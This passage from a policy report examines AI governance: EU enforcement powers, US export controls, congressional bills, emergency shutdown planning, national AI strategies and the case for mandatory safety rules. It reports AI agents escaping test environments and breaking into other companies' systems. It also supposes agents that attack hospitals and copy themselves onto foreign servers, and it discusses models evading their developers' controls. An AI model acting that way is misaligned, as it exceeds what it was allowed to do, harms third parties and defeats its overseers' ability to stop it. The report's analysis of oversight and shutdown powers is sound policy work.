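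SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is right. The law probably covers safety researchers, but it protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, and METR is a private organisation. The researchers would have a better case if they had first raised a qualifying danger with a manager and OpenAI dismissed them partly for that. Neither side has published anything that establishes whether this happened.

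The gap is awkward because frontier laws increasingly rely on outside evaluators. A developer needs to stop staff from sharing its weights or trade secrets with anyone they like. But it would be reasonable to protect an employee who gives an appointed auditor or evaluator honest information relevant to its review, and to let the evaluator keep that information confidential.

### What the European Commission can order

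The Commission has four main powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The provider may have to give access to the source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
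4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information or does not carry out the measures.

Under Article 93, the Commission only "requests" action, but it can fine a company that refuses. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company, and if the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

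These powers suit a problem that develops over weeks. Companies don't need approval before a release, so one could launch a dangerous model and the Commission would start collecting evidence only afterwards. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can restrict what a company offers in Europe, but it has much less power over a model that a Californian laboratory uses only internally.

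The first big test may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, after their agents escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. If it does, it will have to address the argument that the Act doesn't cover research on unreleased models. If it accepted that argument, it could not use the EU's strongest powers to deal with the incidents that prompted the investigations.

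### How Washington stopped two models without a new law

The US has no statute designed to stop a frontier model. Instead, on 12 June 2026, the government issued an export-control directive barring non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that this forced both models off the public market. A company that cannot check every user's citizenship may have to shut everyone out. The think tank notes that Congress had never explicitly given the president such control over model releases.

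The testing scheme that the president had set up ten days earlier is supposed to be voluntary, but companies may not feel free to refuse after the government has removed a competitor's models from sale. The Center for American Progress calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only.

The scheme's rules are unpublished, so it is unclear which models it covers and whether companies may also share those models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A British or Japanese testing institute could therefore lose access to a model because of American rules its staff have never seen.

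The June directive showed that a government can act within days when it wants to, and that a developer can do little to challenge such an action when nobody has written down the grounds for it.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would give the government explicit powers. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

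| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Three representatives, one of them a Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |
| Before release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval | Government can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
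| Speed of AI progress | No limits | No limits | Government can require limits on growth in capabilities |

Under FRONTIER, a company could release its biology model unless an official stepped in. Under MONITOR, it would have to wait for permission, so an understaffed regulator could hold up a harmless model for months. SAFE would place evaluators on site before the company even used the model internally. Early access matters because much of the danger from loss of control arises before release, and evaluators who wait for a finished model have less time.

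SAFE is also the only one of the three that deals directly with AI that speeds up AI research. The regulator could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep humans in meaningful control. Hashim and colleagues believe these powers would allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would be difficult to enforce because there is no agreed way to measure that growth, and evaluators would have to tell dangerous progress from ordinary progress.

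SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text in November.

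All three proposals will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Schiff introduced his on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their proposals in January, though they can reuse the text.

Two narrower proposals deal mainly with emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a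 cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Anthropic's threshold would protect companies from officials who overreact, but it is probably too high. The Hugging Face breach would not have met it. A model that can break into hardened networks might not meet it either until somebody was about to use it for an attack, because the risk has to be imminent. By then, a government might have only hours to act, but evaluators who found such a risk would have up to 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it.

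### The first hours of an emergency

Suppose that AI agents start disabling computers in several hospitals, and copies appear on rented servers in three countries. The government first has to find out whose model is behind the attack. In the days before OpenAI came forward about the Hugging Face breach, a minister would not have known where to send a shutdown order.

If the developer is known, the quickest step is to telephone them. Most companies would probably be alarmed too and stop the model at once, so legal powers matter mainly if the company disputes the evidence or fears losing business. Cloud companies may be able to help even sooner by switching off the rented servers, so a government's plan should include night-time contact numbers for both developers and cloud companies.

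A shutdown also has to be technically possible. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. CSIS found that none of the newer state bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement, and that the EU's legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power. A supporter of the Kill Switch Act, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lieu's announcement *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut their models down. A developer may have copies of a model in many data centres, with customers running them under contract, and can't be relied on to carry out a shutdown order within an hour if its engineers have never tried it.

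Turning off a widely used model can also cause harm. If other hospitals use the same model to read scans or schedule operations, they need to switch to something else before the shutdown, or at least know it is coming. A good exercise would include those hospitals.

General emergency laws can provide some of the missing legal authority. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is too slow or too weak. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days. The government could use them to close a data centre in Britain, but not one abroad. In the United States, export controls and economic sanctions can restrict foreign users more easily than Americans, although the June directive affected both.

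The American cybersecurity agency held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with companies and officials in June 2024, and published a voluntary guide to sharing information in January 2025. Both dealt with cyberattacks rather than a developer's loss of control over its own model. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary on the federal proposals and on a plan that California released in November, asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. A government can answer all these questions in advance without passing a law. After this summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI also called for "well-defined government response capabilities", according to the institute.

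### Models that a government cannot recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. A government can order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model, which would hinder large-scale use because the biggest models need expensive hardware, but it cannot reach every private server. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House left open models out of its testing scheme. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who told Axios that the scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

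This also limits what a government gains by stopping a closed model. If open models stay only months behind at cyber tasks, as in AISI's tests, withdrawing a closed model because of its hacking ability might delay the spread of that ability by less than a year. The delay would be useful mainly if companies and hospitals used it to repair their software.

Access to a model is easier to block when it runs on servers abroad, at least for ordinary users. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks while it made changes. In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had argued that European law did not apply to it. By then DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download its open models and run them at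 home. Neither step required an AI law. But such a block only protects people from a service they choose to use, so it would not stop an agent on a foreign server from attacking an Italian hospital.

### Abuse and error

The James Madison Institute argues that an administration with the power to vet models worth billions could extract concessions from their developers that start out reasonable and end in control over speech. This worry applies more to approval before every release, as under MONITOR, than to a rare emergency order, because a company would need permission for each new model.

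The July version of the FRONTIER Act contained the most detailed safeguards. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive every order, along with a twice-yearly report on the power's use. Disobeying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, so developers would have good reason to comply before contesting the order.

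Letting the government stop a model before a hearing seems right. If the model is harmless, the company loses some revenue and its customers lose a useful tool until the hearing. If the government waits for a hearing and the model is dangerous, no court can undo the harm. The case for acting first is weaker if an order can continue for months, so it should expire unless the government renews it with fresh evidence.

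The bill also made this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The rule might not have prevented the June export controls, because an administration could have justified them on other grounds, such as protecting national security secrets or keeping technology from a rival. A broader rule would cover any order that in practice takes a model off the market, whatever reason the government gives.

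None of these safeguards would help much in a country where judges rarely rule against ministers. A government there might do better to require a court's approval before the order takes effect, with a judge on call at night, and to have a separate testing body put the evidence in writing. This would delay an emergency order, perhaps by a few hours, but it would make the power much harder to use against a company just because the president was annoyed with it.

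## How do existing national AI strategies compare with the proposed minimum?

The EU, South Korea, China and a few American states put legal duties on AI developers. Most other governments rely on strategies and guidance, which usually focus more on investment, skills and adoption than on complaints or testing. These strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

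### Twelve governments and five functions

The table lists each government's strongest measure that deals specifically with AI or automated decisions, so it leaves out ordinary courts, consumer law and emergency laws. It also leaves out US state laws. A "law in force" may be narrow, and its main limit is given in brackets. "Voluntary" covers guidance, agreements with companies, and instructions that a government gives its own offices without a specific law. "Proposed" means a bill or a promise not yet carried out.

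| | Redress | Incident reporting | Independent testing | Duties on developers | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Law in force | Law in force (largest models) | Law in force (AI Office may test models) | Law in force | Law in force |
| South Korea | Law in force (not against public agencies) | Voluntary (finance) | Voluntary | Law in force | Law in force |
| China | Law in force | Law in force (illegal content) | Voluntary | Law in force (public services) | Law in force |
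| United States (federal) | Voluntary (federal agencies) | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Proposed |
| United Kingdom | Law in force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law in force (online content) |
| Japan | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary (advice and public naming) |
| India | Voluntary | Law in force (cyber incidents) | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law in force (online content) |
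| Singapore | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law in force (election deepfakes) |
| Australia | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law in force (online services) |
| Canada | Voluntary (federal offices) | None found | Voluntary | Voluntary | None found |
| Brazil | Law in force | Law in force (courts' own AI) | Law in force (courts' own AI) | Proposed | Law in force (elections) |
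| Kenya | Law in force | Proposed | Proposed | Voluntary | Proposed |

Six of the twelve provide redress by law, and in all six it comes mainly from data protection law rather than from an AI strategy.

Eight places provide a power to intervene by law, but in five of them it covers only online content or elections. Australia's online safety regulator, for example, can act against a service that makes fake nude images of people, but it has no similar power over a developer whose model helps someone design a virus.

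The American entry in the last column understates what the US government can do. In June, it used export controls against two Anthropic models.

### The reasoning behind the strategies

The EU keeps its AI spending plans and its legal duties apart. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and rights, and to spare companies from following 27 different national laws. Through a separate initiative, InvestAI, the EU aims to raise €200 billion in public and private money. In principle, the EU can change its investment plans without weakening anyone's rights, although legislators delayed some of the duties this year to make compliance easier.

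South Korea combined industrial support and safety duties in one statute. Its government wants the country to become a leading AI power, and it kept the safety duties for the largest models narrow. According to Schwab and colleagues, these duties apply only to a model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and could have severe effects. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be in the EU's strictest tier but would not be subject to South Korea's duties for the largest models.

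In the United States, the July 2025 AI Action Plan treats AI as a race that regulation could cause the country to lose. Few of its more than 90 actions concern safety. It tells the government's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and agencies to include AI in their cyber incident response plans. It also suggests that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award some federal funds, which could discourage states from filling gaps in federal safety policy. The June 2026 executive order added a voluntary testing scheme. The Action Plan does not address compensation. The closest thing to federal redress is an April 2025 budget office memorandum, which tells agencies to offer people a human review of high-impact AI decisions where appropriate.

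China's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The country's safety rules come mostly from its internet regulator rather than from this strategy. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that China can add rules quickly by using its existing cybersecurity and data authorities, but that spreading duties over many documents makes it harder to see the limits of the rules.

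The British government accepted all 50 recommendations of its 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, which deals mainly with computing power, data and skilled workers. The government leaves risks to existing regulators, arguing that they know their own sectors. In July 2024 it announced that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but two years later the UK still had no such law. Schwab and colleagues count twelve binding provisions in the UK, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none of them puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

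Japan has a shrinking workforce, and its government presents AI as a way to raise productivity and keep public services running. It wants companies to adopt the technology quickly and expects them to follow official guidance without the threat of fines. Japan has 25 provisions in Schwab and colleagues' data, but none are in binding law, although the country has an AI statute.

India's 2018 strategy promised AI for inclusive growth in areas such as farming and health care. In its 2025 guidelines, the government includes "innovation over restraint" among its principles and says existing laws can deal with most risks. It also proposes an incident database and a safety institute. The spending is further along than the safeguards. By March 2026, India's public computing programme had brought in more than 38,000 specialised AI chips.

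Singapore prefers guidance to statutes because it can revise guidance faster, and because companies want practical instructions before anyone agrees on binding rules. It used this speed to publish a framework for AI agents in January 2026, when most governments were still relying on rules that do not mention agents. Its national AI strategy also sets a target of 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028.

Canada's 2026 strategy, "AI for All", commits the government to expanding its AI safety institute but does not require developers to cooperate with it. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect a general AI law, citing the priority the government gives to commercial uses. An earlier bill lapsed in January 2025. Canada also has a voluntary code for generative AI, but the expert said it had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it. Federal offices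 face stricter rules, since a government directive requires them to tell people how to challenge automated decisions.

Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028, "AI for the Good of All", has a budget of about R$23 billion. More than half is for business innovation, and about R$103 million, less than 0.5%, is for regulation and governance. The country's binding AI rules came instead from the council that oversees the courts, which regulated judges' use of AI, and the electoral court, which restricted synthetic campaign material. The general AI bill was still pending in Congress at the time.

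Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030 aims to make the country a leading African centre for AI. Its three main pillars are infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, with governance as a supporting condition. A standards code already gives organisations voluntary advice, but nearly everything else in Kenya's row has only been proposed in a bill or promised.

### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's government came close to adopting most of the proposed minimum and then changed its mind. It began consulting on AI rules in June 2023 and reported in January 2024 that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. That September, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), which calls the country's regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks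 of AI. The department noted that Australia had few rules on how companies develop AI, though it had long had such rules for gene and nuclear technology.

It proposed that organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings should have to:

1. set up and publish a process for accountability
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and check the quality and origin of their data
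4. test models and systems, and monitor them in use
5. keep humans able to control the system or step in
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, interacts with them or generates content
7. give affected people a way to challenge the use of AI or its outcome
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance
10. undergo an assessment that shows they comply

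The seventh guardrail would have given a rejected job applicant a way to contest the result with the employer. The fourth and tenth covered testing, and most of the others placed duties on developers and deployers. The department proposed to apply the guardrails to general-purpose models too, because nobody can foresee all their uses. The main omission was incident reporting to an authority.

To make the guardrails binding, the government considered adding them to existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law that existing regulators would apply, or passing an AI Act for the whole economy. The minister, Ed Husic, said the government would act "as soon as we can", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*.

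No bill followed. Husic left the cabinet after the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres took over the portfolio. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. On 2 December 2025 the government released its *National AI Plan* (Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), which relies on those existing laws instead and leaves companies with no new duty. MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, takes this to mean that the government will not mandate the guardrails, while Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, describes a pause.

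The government's stated reason is that Australian law is already strong and mostly technology-neutral, so regulators who know their sectors can apply it to AI and ask for changes where they find gaps. It cites a Treasury review that found consumers have the same protections for AI products as for any others. It also argues that businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they are unsure who would be liable, and that explaining existing law would help them.

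The prospect of investment probably also influenced the government's choice of light regulation. Companies had announced plans for Australian data centres that could exceed A$100 billion, and the government wanted more investment. MinterEllison writes that the light regulation seems designed to speed up investment, and Johnson writes that the government gave business what it wanted.

The Treasury review is good evidence about customers who buy faulty AI products, but much weaker evidence about job applicants or benefit claimants, who have bought nothing. It also does not address the department's own finding, fifteen months earlier, that few rules applied to AI development. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that legal and academic experts made a similar criticism, although others welcomed the focus on innovation.

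Several smaller measures replaced the guardrails. A new AI Safety Institute tests models and advises regulators, but it cannot make developers do anything. The government's Guidance for AI Adoption sets out six voluntary practices for businesses, including testing and human control, and another guide explains how to label AI-generated content. Ministers were also considering restrictions on "nudify" apps and reforms to reduce algorithmic bias. For a major AI incident, the government would use its general crisis plan, after clarifying each department's role.

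The seventh guardrail has only a partial replacement. The government is working on a consistent legal framework for automated decisions by public bodies, which should keep a human official accountable for important ones. After Robodebt, these are arguably the decisions from which Australians most need protection. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to privacy law will also require companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate. A rejected applicant may then learn that software was involved, but the amendment gives her no right to challenge the result.

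### How much of the text is binding

Australia's reliance on guidance is typical. Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions in twenty jurisdictions, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea 8. The other sixteen jurisdictions have 21 in total.

The researchers count ten jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own. They name nine: Chile, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland. The tenth is presumably the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. France and Germany are in a much stronger position than the others because EU law applies there directly.

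Australia has 45 provisions and the UK 44, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but their binding provisions all concern particular sectors. South Korea has only 16 provisions, and half of them are binding.

| | Provisions | Binding provisions |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 |

The wording is often weak as well. Almost half of the provisions (181) are recommendations, and more than half of those make no specific party accountable for ignoring them. Binding texts are often vague about what they cover. Fifteen of the twenty binding laws and regulations in the survey never define general-purpose AI, whereas nearly half of the non-binding documents do.

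Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing large-scale risks require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Without such a requirement, a banking supervisor might never learn that a developer's assessment had found its model could disrupt the banking system.

Bans have a similar weakness. The researchers found 127, of which 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, and 56% include nothing about how to detect a breach. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 lack any means of detection, a higher share than among conditional bans. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans are usually in criminal codes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans tend to belong to systems that already have inspectors. A government that wants to ban something outright should therefore also decide who will look for breaches.

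Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas the survey covers, if EU law counts for France and Germany. Only the EU, the UK, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one in every area. Even this count is generous, because some of Brazil's provisions are in its unpassed bill and none of Japan's are binding.

The 22% should not be read as a world average, since the researchers did not pick the twenty jurisdictions at random.

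### The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and also looks for signs that governments carry out their policies. Financial Nigeria reported that the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July. Local researchers, one in each country, gathered more than 68,000 pieces of data on government policy, civil society's work, and the conditions that make responsible AI possible.

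The average score was about 35 out of 100, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Countries in the Global North averaged 55 and those in the Global South 27. Norway scored highest, at 74.66.

| Country | Score |
|---|---|
| Brazil | 63.30 |
| Australia | 56.40 |
| Japan | 55.66 |
| Canada | 55.17 |
| United States | 53.34 |
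| South Korea | 47.69 |
| Singapore | 45.21 |
| China | 43.58 |
| Kenya | 39.53 |

South Korea has a binding AI law but scores below Japan and Australia, partly because the data end in September 2025, before the Korean law took effect and before Australia dropped its guardrails. The index also measures topics that an AI safety law may barely cover, such as workers' rights, cultural diversity and the environment, so a country can score well with few of the five functions in place.

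Only 73 of the 135 countries assessed had adopted a national AI policy or an equivalent. Where countries had an active policy, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. Of 215 recent policies, 164 are non-binding.

Most countries also do not require their government to disclose its own AI systems. The index found that only 18% did, although 58% had some policy on transparency in AI. It also found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries.

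Each country had one researcher, so some of the differences between close scores may reflect how strict each researcher was. Small gaps, such as the half point between Japan and Canada, mean little.

An index from a Chinese centre ranks the United States first and China second (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026), whereas the Global Index ranks China only fifth in Asia. The Chinese centre emphasises balanced development and sharing the benefits of AI worldwide, while the Global Index is based on human rights. Neither ranking alone shows whether a country has a working complaints body.

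### Scoring a whole portfolio

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a way to score countries that lets readers check each judgement. An evaluator first fixes a cutoff date and lists every law, strategy, guideline and budget in the country's policy portfolio. This prevents her from adding a flattering document later. She then gives each detailed question, or sub-criterion, a score from 1 to 5 and cites the provision that supports it:

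- 1: a proper search finds nothing
- 2: the portfolio mentions the issue but makes no specific commitment
- 3: there is a concrete provision with important details missing
- 4: the provisions are clear and cover most of the issue
- 5: the provisions are detailed and specify who does what, and how

If she can't tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because the documents are not public, she marks the question "not scorable" instead of giving a 1. A secretive government doesn't lose points for this, but the report on its score has to show how many questions were marked this way.

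The sub-criteria belong to 25 criteria, and the criteria to five categories: risk governance and safety; effectiveness and feasibility; comprehensiveness and scope; user rights, protection and agency; and socioeconomic impact and innovation. The total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the weights of its sub-criterion, criterion and category. By default, the weights are equal at each level, so the total is the average of the five category scores.

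Suppose two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, get these results:

| Category | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance and safety | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| User rights, protection and agency | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Arden tests frontier models thoroughly but gives people almost no way to challenge a decision, while Belmar has excellent complaints procedures but hardly any safeguards against dangerous models. Their totals are identical, even though the woman with the fraud score would be much better off in Belmar.

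The ranking also depends on how the categories are weighted. If safety counted for 40% and each other category for 15%, Arden would score about 3.4 and Belmar about 2.6. Giving the extra weight to user rights instead would put Belmar ahead. Prabhakar and colleagues want evaluators to announce any special weights before they start, also publish the result under the default weights, and compare category scores before totals. Their August 2026 paper explains the method but gives no full country scores.

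One sub-criterion is legal force. If the evaluator considers only each place's main AI document, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's Framework Act would both score 5, because they are binding primary legislation. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would score 2. It is detailed and official, but no company has to follow it.

The three-point difference hardly affects the total. Legal force is one of at least four sub-criteria under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in its category. With equal weights, it makes up at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 of the total, or about 0.8%, so Singapore would lose no more than 0.025 points. It would lose more points under other sub-criteria because it lacks penalties, but readers who care mainly about binding law would need to look up the legal force score separately.

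A score of 5 for legal force also does not measure results. Suppose that companies in Germany and Singapore both use software to screen job applicants in December 2026. The AI Act is fully binding, but its rules for hiring software do not apply for another year. The Singaporean company might already be testing its software with the government's free toolkit, or it might never have used the toolkit, and the scores would be the same in either case.

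## Should these mechanisms be required by law or left voluntary?

Requiring a mechanism by law is worthwhile only if it changes what companies and public offices do. Governments have tried both voluntary promises and statutes, but there is little evidence on whether either changes behavior, and it covers some mechanisms much better than others.

### The case for compulsion

A developer that skips a safety test saves money and releases its model sooner, but many of the people the model could harm are not the developer's customers. Customers can ask for a safer product or buy from another company, but a hospital that an AI agent attacks from outside can do neither. Liability gives the developer some reason to protect such outsiders, but only up to the amount it can afford to pay in damages.

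Outsiders also know much less than the developer. In October 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed part of Anthropic's internal report on the risks from its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that the company probably monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, so a bank choosing between two models would not have seen them.

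A right gives people little protection if the organisation it is meant to protect them from can withdraw it. For example, a welfare office could set up a voluntary appeals process and close it once the appeals became a nuisance. Offices with the worst software would have the most reason to do this, because they would receive the most appeals.

Competition can also punish a careful company. Suppose that two invented developers, Alder and Birch, are about to release rival models. Each can spend $1 billion and three months on thorough tests, or skip them. The market is worth $20 billion in profit. They share it equally if they release at the same time, but a company that releases three months before its rival gets $15 billion of it. Each untested model also costs both companies an average of $2 billion, because an accident with either one puts customers off AI in general. Their profits, in billions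 of dollars, would be:

| | Birch tests | Birch skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | Alder 9, Birch 9 | Alder 2, Birch 13 |
| Alder skips the tests | Alder 13, Birch 2 | Alder 6, Birch 6 |

Alder and Birch each earn $4 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. So both skip them and earn $6 billion each, although they would earn $9 billion each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't include the harm to everybody else.

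A law requiring the tests would change the result if companies expected to lose more than $4 billion by skipping them. If the authority caught half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales, and California's $1 million per violation would make no difference. When this much money is at stake, an authority would achieve more than a fine could by keeping an untested model off the market, because that removes the head start.

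The argument depends on how much a head start is worth. If Alder won no extra customers by releasing early, it would earn $8 billion by skipping the tests and $9 billion by running them, and both companies would test even without a law. In this example, a company would skip the tests only if the head start brought in more than $1 billion.

Real developers do seem to feel competitive pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive had called for a slowdown. Faster development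 leaves less time for tests, though it does not prove that a company is skipping them.

### The case for voluntary adoption

Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, so a detailed rule might require the wrong precautions. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock also argue that regulation is harder to undo than people expect, so a mistaken rule may last for years.

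Rules for frontier models may become outdated even faster. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers found ways to improve a model's reasoning through extra training after the main run. Many legal thresholds were written before this discovery and would not have covered the resulting models, even though these were plainly at the frontier.

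Ball also estimates that AI software becomes about 400% more efficient each year. If this cuts the computation a given capability needs to a quarter every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years, below even the EU's threshold. As companies buy more computing power, the same threshold would also start to cover smaller firms that might struggle to comply. Ball would regulate the leading companies as a whole instead of individual models.

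Legislatures are also slow, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Companies can change a voluntary practice in a week and follow the same one in every country. They may also tell a testing institute more if it cannot punish them.

Another worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have overridden much state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing". The risk of capture is a good reason to check who drafted a bill, but it does little to support voluntary standards, because companies usually write those themselves.

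### What companies did with their promises

Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to have outsiders test their models and to protect the model weights from theft. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence of each in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

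The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its weights well without publishing how, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. But the evidence came from the companies themselves, so some scores could be too high. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because the companies may have planned the same measures anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each, which suggests that promises work best for large companies with a reputation for safety to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after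 making a promise, companies report what they have done.

Twenty companies joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced at the 2024 Seoul summit. They promised to publish a safety framework and to hold back any model whose severe risks they could not reduce enough. Publishing a framework was easy, since it required only a document. But according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by November 2025.

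The frameworks that did appear promise fairly little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve of them for SaferAI against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

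The wording often lets companies avoid acting. Many frameworks say only that the developer "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. Several measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, so a company could use a competitor's lower standards to justify its own. Some companies have weakened their promises without clearly explaining why. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

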